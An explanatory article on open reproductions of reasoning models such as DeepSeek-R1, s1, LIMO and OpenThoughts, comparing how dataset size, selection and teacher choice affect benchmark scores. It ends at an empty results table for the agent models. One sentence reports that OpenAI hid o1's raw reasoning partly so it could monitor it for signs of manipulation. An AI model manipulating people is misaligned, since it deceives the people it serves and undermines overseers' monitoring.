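# Open reproductions of reasoning models: what small research groups have shown about data quantity and distillation

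## What a reasoning model is and what an open reproduction copies

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long worked solution, with checks and corrections, before it gives its answer. OpenAI introduced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Raschka (2026) observed in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that by October 2026 almost all current language models were reasoning models or offered a reasoning mode. An open reproduction is an attempt by people outside the original company to build a comparable model and publish the data, code or weights that others need to repeat the work. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), the training sets of these projects range from 817 to 1.4 million worked solutions. Researchers still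 disagree about how much of that data is necessary.

Reproductions began in earnest with R1 because o1 had given outsiders little to copy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 74% on a hard school mathematics contest, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, but users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the full text for the sake of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on o1's reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025 with its reasoning visible and its weights under the permissive MIT licence, and expressly allowed customers to use its outputs for fine-tuning and distillation (DeepSeek,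 2025). Anyone could now collect R1's answers and reasoning on thousands of questions and train another model on them. Some developers have since restricted access to reasoning text.

### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of general text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain the model underneath R1. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training,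 answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

The first step towards that second behavior is instruction tuning. Developers still train the model to predict the next token, but the training text now consists only of questions or requests followed by good answers. An instruction-tuned model responds in the right format, and on a difficult mathematics problem it typically gives an answer after a short explanation.

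Before answering, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, a long worked solution that includes its checks and false starts. In one trace that DeepSeek published, the model works on a contest problem: find the n for which the smallest possible value of a sum of square roots is a whole number. It derives the formula √(n⁴ + 289) for that value, stops because the result looks too simple, rechecks the derivation, and then finds n = 12 by factoring 289. It then checks the answer by substituting 12 into the formula, which gives 145. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's training data average about 6,100 tokens, or several pages of text.

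A model can acquire this habit by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to predict given example outputs token by token. When a stronger model wrote those outputs, the stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. One example consists of a question *q* and one trace *c* with tokens *c*₁ to *c*_T. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the student assigns to the trace's tokens:

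$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid q, c_1, \ldots, c_{t-1})
$$

Here θ is the student's parameters, and π is the probability the student assigns to a token given the question and all earlier tokens of the trace. Zhang and colleagues write the same quantity more compactly, as the log-probability of the whole trace, averaged over the dataset.

Suppose the question is "What is 7 + 5?" and the teacher's trace has four tokens: a wrong first guess, a correction, the right answer and a marker that ends the text. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

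| Token in the trace | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "13" | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "12" | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Total | | 6.21 |

The largest contribution comes from "Wait", because the student assigned a very low probability to a correction at that point. If training raises that probability to 0.50, the total falls to about 3.9. Over many traces, adjustments like this make the student more likely to stop and check. But predicting "13" also lowers the loss. The formula doesn't distinguish right steps from wrong ones, so projects that need correct traces have to filter them before training.

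Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the teacher's text with the model's own attempts. In the method DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes 16 attempts at each question. For a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. (DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward, for the correct format, which the example below leaves out.) The algorithm then converts the reward *r* of attempt *i* into an "advantage":

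$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}
$$

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of RL therefore depends on a model that already succeeds sometimes, whereas a student can imitate a trace for a problem it has never solved.

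### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence about reproductions consists of scores on a few public tests:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. One year's problems number 30, and each has a whole number as its answer.
- MATH-500, or MATH500, is a set of 500 competition problems, on the whole easier than those of AIME.
- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level.
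- LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests as they appear, and runs each submitted program against test cases.
- SWE-Bench Verified presents real bug reports from public software projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.
- Terminal-Bench sets tasks for an agent, meaning a model that issues commands and reads the results over many turns, in a computer's command line.

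The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, evaluators often sample many attempts per problem and average the results; DeepSeek sampled 64 per problem for AIME. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, which can be much higher. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 90.0% at pass@64. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points.

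### How DeepSeek built R1 and its students

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1 in stages, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They had first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to this base model, without worked solutions. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. With R1, they tried to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability while making the traces easier to read.

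The first stage is the "cold start". The team collected thousands of varied questions, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept the traces that were readable and ended in the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned version of the base model, then rewrote these in a more natural style. Human annotators supplied example rewrites and checked the output. SFT on this set produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited size of the cold-start data.

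The team then ran a round of RL on questions with checkable answers. They added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance. After this round, the AIME score recovered to 74.0%.

The third stage produced the dataset that later projects have tried to rebuild. The model from the RL round wrote several traces for each of a large set of questions, and the team kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule could not be used to check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. The team also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, some of which came from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The full dataset had 804,745 examples, including 395,285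 in mathematics, 211,129 in code and only about 20,000 in science and logic combined.

These examples average 5,355 tokens each and total about 4.3 billion, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek had used for pretraining. A code example has about 7,400 tokens and a general one about 1,400, so two datasets with the same number of examples can differ fivefold in the amount of text.

The team then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it by SFT on the 800,000 examples, for two to three passes. This model reached 78.1% on AIME 2024. A final round of RL, which now also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, brought the finished R1 to 79.8%. The last round improved general conversation much more. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the quality of open-ended answers, the score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

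R1 was thus trained partly by imitating an earlier version of itself. Guo and colleagues also trained six smaller models, from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series, on the same 800,000 examples, again for two to three passes. They did not apply RL to these R1-Distill models, although they expected it to improve them substantially, and left that work to other researchers. They did compare distillation with RL on one of the starting models, and distillation performed better. The table shows the pass@1 percentages that DeepSeek reported.

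| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
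| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Distillation here means training a student on text written by a teacher, which must be a model that already reasons. People sometimes say the student is "distilled from a base model", but the base model is the student before training, and one like that in Lambert's example would have no reasoning traces to offer. The term "base model" is also only roughly accurate for DeepSeek's six, because Meta had already instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. "Starting model" is safer because it covers both cases.

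"Distillation" also has an older sense, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. DeepSeek instead trained its students only on the teacher's finished text. This method is easy to copy because a teacher's ordinary users receive only text.

It is also slightly unclear which model was the teacher. Guo and colleagues attribute the reasoning traces to the checkpoint after the first RL round when they describe the data, but they attribute the examples to DeepSeek-R1 when they describe the students. The more detailed description favors the checkpoint. Outside groups never had that checkpoint and have mostly used the finished R1, so even a careful copy of the procedure has a somewhat different teacher.

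### What a project can reproduce

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of the method but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, did not publish the training data or the full training configurations. Projects to "reproduce R1" have to decide which missing parts to rebuild, and the phrase is used for at least four different kinds of work.

The smallest part that a reproduction can copy is the dataset. A group gathers questions, removes duplicates, has R1 write one or more traces for each question, and discards the traces that fail a check. The check is usually a program that compares answers for mathematics, a set of tests for code, and often another language model for other subjects. The group can publish the dataset without training a model.

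Reproducing the distillation step means training a student on such a dataset and comparing it with one of DeepSeek's. *Open R1*, a project by Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's openly available AI software, did this in May 2025 with 350,000 verified traces from R1. The developers started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they had modified to handle longer texts, according to the model card for Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*. In Hugging Face's own tests, the student scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. It was behind on MATH-500, at 89.0% to 93.5%.

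Hugging Face called this a replication of the DeepSeek student's reasoning capabilities, which is fair if it means roughly similar scores. The result does not show that 350,000 examples train a model as well as 800,000, because the two datasets contain different questions, Hugging Face left out the general examples, and its published recipe makes five passes over the data, compared with two to three for DeepSeek's.

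The RL step is separate work, with or without a teacher. It requires questions with checkable answers and a system that generates and scores large numbers of attempts during training. The second of Open R1's three goals is to reproduce this step by replicating R1-Zero. The third is to go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages, as DeepSeek did.

Even that third goal takes the base model as given. Reproducing the whole pipeline would include pretraining, which takes far more compute. Guo and colleagues put training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the SFT data at 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at rental prices. Lambert gives a figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is one of the few organizations that pretrain their own models and also publish the data. According to Lambert,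 the RL stage alone of its Olmo 3.1 Think 32B used 200 GPUs for four weeks. Hugging Face's instructions for training its 7-billion-parameter student assume a single machine with eight GPUs. A university group can afford that run and can afford to repeat it with a different dataset.

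## Single training runs, from 800 examples to 1.4 million

About ten days before DeepSeek released R1, the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, published Sky-T1-32B-Preview. The team wanted to match o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's open reasoning model. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview, and cost less than $450.

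About 10,000 of the traces dealt with competition mathematics and 5,000 with programming; most of the rest covered science and puzzles. NovaSky discarded traces whose answers or programs failed the usual checks. At first, only about 25% of QwQ's solutions on one programming dataset passed, because the final program was not always in the place the checker read it from. After GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the traces in a uniform format, more than 90% passed.

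In an earlier trial, NovaSky used only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, and the student model also scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. When the team added programming traces, the score fell to 36.7%. Harder problems in both subjects brought it back to 43.3%. The final dataset was at least four times as large as the first and produced the same AIME score, although it improved the student's programming.

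Two days after R1's release, the start-up Bespoke Labs repeated the Sky-T1 procedure with R1 as the teacher. *Bespoke-Stratos* reports 63.3% on AIME 2024, 20 points above Sky-T1, again with about 17,000 examples. Bespoke Labs also used R1's traces without rewriting them and had GPT-4o-mini judge the mathematics answers. NovaSky's rule-based checker had often rejected correct solutions because it failed to find the answer in them, and the new judge raised the share of solutions kept from 25% to 73%. These changes make it unclear how much of the 20-point gain came from R1, but the gain did not come from a larger dataset.

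### Selecting a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. They then gave every question to two ordinary Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and dropped any question that either could solve, which left 24,496.

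Muennighoff and colleagues called their final set of 1,000 examples s1K. They took 384 of them from correct traces in sources they trusted: earlier AIME contests, GPQA questions outside the test set, and MATH problems with especially long traces. To choose each of the other 616, a program picked a subject area at random, such as geometry or quantum theory, and ranked its questions from longest trace to shortest. It then drew one at random, with each question half as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it. The researchers did not require every answer to be correct, and by their own grading only 53.6% of the traces in s1K are.

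More than a third of s1K comes from the same families of questions as the three benchmarks used in the s1 paper. The s1 paper removed questions that shared a run of eight words with a test question, but the student model still trained on the type of problem it would be tested on.

To find out whether the selection mattered, they trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on other subsets and on the whole pool:

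| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 questions at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The full pool of 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The main evidence for careful selection comes from AIME, where s1K beat the random set by 13.3 points, or four problems. On GPQA Diamond, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two sets includes zero. A set of the 1,000 longest traces scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, slightly better than s1K, but did worse on the other two tests.

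Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the full pool offers no substantial gain over s1K, but their interval for AIME is too wide to support that conclusion. It runs from 13.3 points in favor of s1K to 20.0 points in favor of the pool, so the pool's true advantage could be as large as six problems in 30. The comparison also changes the kind of question along with the number, because the pool contains all the easy questions that the filter had removed. It therefore doesn't show what training on 59,000 questions as hard as those in s1K would have done. It does show that a 7 GPU-hour run on s1K scored close to a 394 GPU-hour run on the full pool.

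The score that made s1 well known, 56.7% on AIME 2024, also relied on "budget forcing", which controls the length of the reasoning during answering without changing the model's weights. If the reasoning gets too long, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the reasoning is about to end too early, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

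Blocking the marker twice raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, and blocking it four times raised it to 56.7%, a total gain of two problems. Blocking it six times brought no further improvement, and too many repetitions could send the model into a loop. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a method that extends a single trace can recover from an early mistake only if the model revises its own text, because the method never tries a separate approach in parallel. The relevant score for comparing training sets is 50.0%, the result without blocking.

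A week after the release, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's and kept the 1,000 questions. The resulting model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 without any added "Wait". On the 2025 contest it scored 50.0%, up from 26.7% for the original. Adding "Wait" once or twice no longer changed either score.

### The "less is more" claim

In *LIMO*, short for "less is more for reasoning", Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most general claim of any of these groups. They write that if a model has absorbed enough knowledge of a subject in pretraining, "sophisticated reasoning capabilities can emerge through minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations". On this account, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, not on how hard the task is. The model also needs room to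 write a long solution.

This is a version of the elicitation hypothesis, which holds that a small training set brings out abilities the starting model already has rather than creating new ones. Muennighoff and colleagues offer the same explanation for s1. Both groups cite LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, which found that 1,000 examples could be enough to teach a model to follow users' preferences.

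Ye and colleagues began with a pool of tens of millions of mathematics problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. Next they ran much stronger models on the remainder, including R1 itself, and kept only problems on which even these often failed. After balancing the topics, they had 817 problems. (A later version of the dataset has 800.)

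LIMO gathered several solutions to each problem from official answer keys, human experts, R1 and other models, and discarded those with wrong answers. The whole team then read through solutions together to identify what made some better than others. They settled on a clear structure with more detail at difficult steps, explanations that build up gradually, and very frequent checking. They used rules and a language model to select the final solutions by these criteria. LIMO's small dataset therefore required extensive filtering, and its traces come from several teachers.

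Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on this set, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500. Before training, Ye and colleagues had measured it at 16.5% and 79.4%. They also trained the same starting model on two datasets more than a hundred times as large:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 16.5 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath subset | 100,000 | 6.5 | 32.3 |
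| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 72.8 |

The 40.5-point improvement that Ye and colleagues highlight is the difference in score between the model trained on LIMO and the one trained on the NuminaMath subset. That subset contains ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than the long traces of a reasoning model, and training on it made the starting model worse. This is good evidence that 100,000 unsuitable solutions can do harm, but it does little to establish how many suitable ones a model needs.

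OpenThoughts-114k is the fairer comparison because R1 generated its traces. LIMO leads it by 7 points on AIME. But the OpenThoughts project trained the same starting model on the same 114,000 examples and reports 68.0% for it, on the model card for *OpenThinker2-32B*. That is 18 points higher than Ye and colleagues' result for the same data and 11 points higher than LIMO's score. Training settings or testing methods could account for the difference, and either would be enough to reverse the ranking. The average over ten benchmarks also favors LIMO because none of them tests programming, the subject of about 20,000 of the 114,000 examples.

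LIMO shows that a few hundred examples can turn one model into a strong solver of contest mathematics. The result depends on the model, as the hypothesis predicts. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same data, it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024. They did not use these runs to test whether more examples of the same quality would have raised the first model's score further.

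### From 114,000 examples to 1.4 million

Other groups focused on collecting more traces. The OpenThoughts project grew out of Bespoke-Stratos and involves researchers from more than a dozen universities and companies. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first dataset as an extension of Bespoke-Stratos, with more questions from the kinds of sources NovaSky had used. It has 89,000 mathematics questions, 20,000 on programming, 4,000 on science and about 1,000 puzzles. R1 wrote the traces, and the team removed those with wrong answers. For the second dataset, released in April 2025 with one million examples, the team compared 26 sources of questions and drew on the best. It also included 600,000 checked mathematics traces from Hugging Face's Open R1 project and about 200,000 others that nobody had checked.

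Hugging Face trained the 7-billion-parameter student described earlier on Mixture-of-Thoughts, its own collection of 350,000 traces. The developers tuned the mathematics and programming parts separately, then combined them with a science part. The project had earlier released two narrower sets, one of which contains 100,000 solutions to 10,000 programming problems, an average of ten per problem. With Mixture-of-Thoughts, Hugging Face declared the first of its three goals complete in May 2025.

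The largest dataset came from a group that publishes as a-m-team. In *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) took about 500,000 examples from existing collections and had R1 write traces for 900,000 more questions. They removed near-duplicates and some of the easier questions, then checked the answers. They used scores from other models for tasks without a checkable answer. Their sources include the smaller datasets s1K, LIMO, Bespoke-Stratos, the first OpenThoughts dataset and one from Open R1.

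Zhao and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, as DeepSeek had for its 32-billion-parameter student. Their model scored 72.7% on AIME 2024, against the 72.6% DeepSeek had reported for its student, which was trained on 800,000 examples. It led by about two points on each of the other three benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues allow the dataset to be used only for research.

The table lists the eight runs by number of examples, with the AIME 2024 score that each group published.

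| Model | Starting model | Teacher | Examples | Selection | Stated training compute | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1, other models and people | 817 | Very hard problems, best-written solutions | Not stated | 57.1 |
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | Hard questions, many subjects, long traces | 7 H100-hours | 50.0 (56.7 with budget forcing) |
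| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | Correct answers | 152 H100-hours, about $450 | 43.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 | 17,000 | Correct answers, better checker | Not stated | 63.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 | 114,000 | Correct answers | Not stated | 68.0 |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 | 350,000 | Correct answers, mixture tuned by subject | Not stated | 52.7 |
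| OpenThinker2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 | 1 million | Best of 26 question sources | 25,600 A100-hours | 76.7 |
| AM-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Mostly R1 | 1.4 million | Harder questions, no near-duplicates, checked answers | Not stated | 72.7 |

### What the advertised costs leave out

NovaSky's $450 is the price of renting eight H100 GPUs for 19 hours, at just under $3 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the final training run of s1 would cost about $20. These are accurate prices for the final run if someone already has the data, but they leave out most of the expense of reaching that point.

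The first omission is the work of developing the teacher models, QwQ, Gemini and R1, and then running them. For s1, Gemini wrote reasoning traces for all 59,029 questions, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept 1,000. The traces averaged about 3,600 tokens, so Gemini generated some 212 million tokens for a training set of 4.7 million. During the selection for LIMO, R1 and other large models made several attempts at each candidate problem that had passed the first filter, before the researchers read any solutions.

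The $20 figure also omits a much larger cost, the pretraining and instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba paid for. If the elicitation hypothesis is right, most of the reasoning ability came from that training, so the figure is even less representative of what the ability cost to create.

The groups also did training runs that did not produce the published model. NovaSky tried student models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which improved only a little and often produced repetitive text, and it trained at least two other versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. Muennighoff and colleagues used 394 GPU-hours for the comparison with the full pool, 56 times as many as for s1. Hugging Face lists ten trial experiments that it ran before its final run to test settings such as the learning rate. A group that downloads the finished dataset and recipe can skip all this, so the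 low figures do apply to repeating a result, but they are a poor guide to the budget for finding a new one.

### Why the table cannot settle the effect of size

The table suggests that more data helps, with diminishing returns, but other differences between the models can be large enough to hide or imitate an effect of quantity. OpenThinker2, trained on a million examples, scores about 20 points higher than LIMO, trained on 817. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos also differ by 20 points, although they were trained on the same number of examples. In s1.1, replacing Gemini's traces with R1's for the same questions raised the AIME 2025 score by 23 points. Hariri and colleagues make the general point that two open reasoning models may differ at once in their training data, style of reasoning, computing budget and method of choosing an answer, so comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of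 any one of these.

The scores are not directly comparable either. Ye and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16.5% on AIME 2024 before training, and NovaSky measured it at 16.7%, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured it at 26.7%. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues normally used one. These baseline scores for the same model differ by as much as ten points, which is half the gap between LIMO and OpenThinker2.

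Even within one project, dataset size and recipe tend to change together. Guha and colleagues report the following scores for four generations of 7-billion-parameter student models, counting Bespoke-Stratos as the first. R1 was the teacher for the first three.

| Student | Examples | What else changed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | More questions from similar sources | 29.3 | 25.3 |
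| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | New question sources, some unchecked traces | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | New question selection, 16 traces per question, no answer checks, QwQ-32B as teacher | 69.0 | 53.3 |

The AIME 2024 scores rise steadily with the number of examples, but dataset size can't explain the whole rise. From 17,000 to 114,000 examples, the dataset doubles about 2.7 times and the score rises by 15.0 points, or 5.5 points per doubling. The next step gives 10 points per doubling. In the last step, the dataset grows by only a fifth, about a quarter of a doubling, and the score rises by 8.3 points, equivalent to 32 per doubling. On AIME 2025, the three rates are 4.6, 4.3 and 55 points per doubling. Dataset size could not plausibly have such a large effect in the last step alone, so most of that gain must come from the recipe. The gains in the two earlier steps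 can't be divided between dataset size and recipe.

The number of passes over the training data also changed. NovaSky's recipe, which Bespoke Labs followed, makes three passes, while OpenThinker2-7B had five, according to OpenThoughts' model card, *OpenThinker2-7B*. Bespoke Labs had also measured its own 7-billion-parameter student at 20.0% on AIME 2024, not 14.3%. Using that score would reduce the first gain by more than a third.

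The size of the student also matters. Going from the 114,000-example dataset to the million-example one raised the AIME 2024 score of the 7-billion-parameter student by 31.4 points, but that of the 32-billion-parameter student by only 8.7. Guha and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 1.4 million examples from Zhao and colleagues. It scored 28.3%, about the same as OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on less than a tenth as much data. A larger model trained on the same 1.4 million examples had scored 72.7%. Measuring what additional examples contribute requires keeping the student and the recipe fixed while the dataset grows, as Guha and colleagues did when developing the OpenThinker3 recipe.

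## The same recipe at increasing dataset sizes

Guha and colleagues built the OpenThoughts3 recipe in steps. They chose where to get questions, how many sources to mix, which questions to keep, how many answers to collect for each, whether to discard any answers, and which teacher to use. At each step they compared the options on 31,600 examples. They then took the winning recipe from each step and ran a size sweep, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on datasets that grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. (The sizes follow a logarithmic scale. Because √10 is about 3.16, 31,600 lies halfway between 10,000 and 100,000.)

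Plotting scores against dataset size gives one curve for each version of the recipe. Each curve shows the effect of adding data, and the gaps between curves at the same size show the effect of improving the recipe. Scores rose strongly with the number of examples, and later versions of the recipe generally scored higher at the same size. The largest gains between versions came from the choice of question sources, question filters and teacher. The effect of size was clearer in mathematics and programming than in science. The final recipe was not the best one for science, because Guha and colleagues had chosen each part of it by its average score over all subjects.

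The researchers took the rising curves as a sign that more data would help further, and built a dataset of 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Their published averages roughly show how much the extra data helped. With 31,600 mathematics examples from the final teacher, QwQ-32B, the student averaged 71.6% on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a school contest easier than AIME. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 27 times as many mathematics examples, averaged 84.2%. In programming, the average over three benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 42.6% with eight times as many examples. Some of these gains may come from the other subjects in the final mix, because in the earlier runs 31,600 programming examples alone raised the mathematics average from 46.3% to 58.7%.

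The final recipe collects 16 answers to each question and counts each answer as a separate example, so 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions (about 53,000 in mathematics, 16,000 in programming and 6,000 in science). At the same ratio, a set of 31,600 examples covers about 2,000 questions. Because the number of questions grew along with the number of examples, we can't tell from the increase from 31,600 to 1.2 million whether the student model needed more questions or more examples.

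### Other datasets on the same student

Guha and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other groups' datasets. Two were about as large as their own: the 1.4 million examples from Zhao and colleagues, and a million that Nvidia had collected for its Nemotron Nano model.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (June 2024 to January 2025) | GPQA Diamond | Average of 12 benchmarks |
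|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.4 million | 28.7 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron Nano | 1 million | 41.3 | 42.2 | 52.9 | 47.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 55.3 |

At about a million examples, AIME 2025 scores differed by 25 points depending on the dataset. The largest of the three datasets produced the lowest scores. On GPQA Diamond, OpenThoughts3 was less than a point ahead of the Nvidia data, so its advantage is mainly in mathematics and programming.

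OpenThoughts3 also led at smaller sizes, where Guha and colleagues compared it with s1.1 and LIMO. This is a fairer test of the "less is more" claim than LIMO's own comparison with datasets more than a hundred times as large. It suggests that, at least for this student, about a thousand carefully selected examples have no special advantage over an equally small sample from a recipe designed for mass production. But Ye and colleagues made their claim about models that already know the subject well, and a model with 7 billion parameters may not know enough mathematics for the claim to apply.

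In Guha and colleagues' tests, OpenThinker3-7B averages 55.3%, 12.4 points above DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 2.1 points above Nvidia's finished Nemotron-Nano-8B. Nvidia's model was trained on 3.9 million examples and also with RL. The lead over DeepSeek's model is less certain on GPQA Diamond. Guha and colleagues report a lead of 20.5 points on that test, but they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Against DeepSeek's figure, the lead is 4.6 points.

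### The OpenThinkerAgent series

In June 2026 the same project published a sweep of dataset sizes for agents, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on up to 100,000 agent trajectories, each a record of an agent's thoughts, commands and results on one task. The teacher was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model.

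The tasks come from four sources. Two of them, SWE-Smith and IssueTasks, contain synthetic software bugs for the agent to fix. The other two contain questions that people posted on Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, one for general computing (SuperUser) and one for the cryptocurrency Tezos. The teacher attempted the tasks in Terminus-2, a harness that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The team kept only trajectories with at least five turns.

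The project released models trained on datasets of several sizes and tested them in the same harness, three times per task. SWE-Bench Verified-100 is a sample of 100 of the benchmark's 500 bug reports. OpenThoughts-TBLite is a set of 100 tasks that the project built as a quicker substitute for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks.

| Trajectories | SWE-Bench Verified-100 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
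|---|---|---|---|
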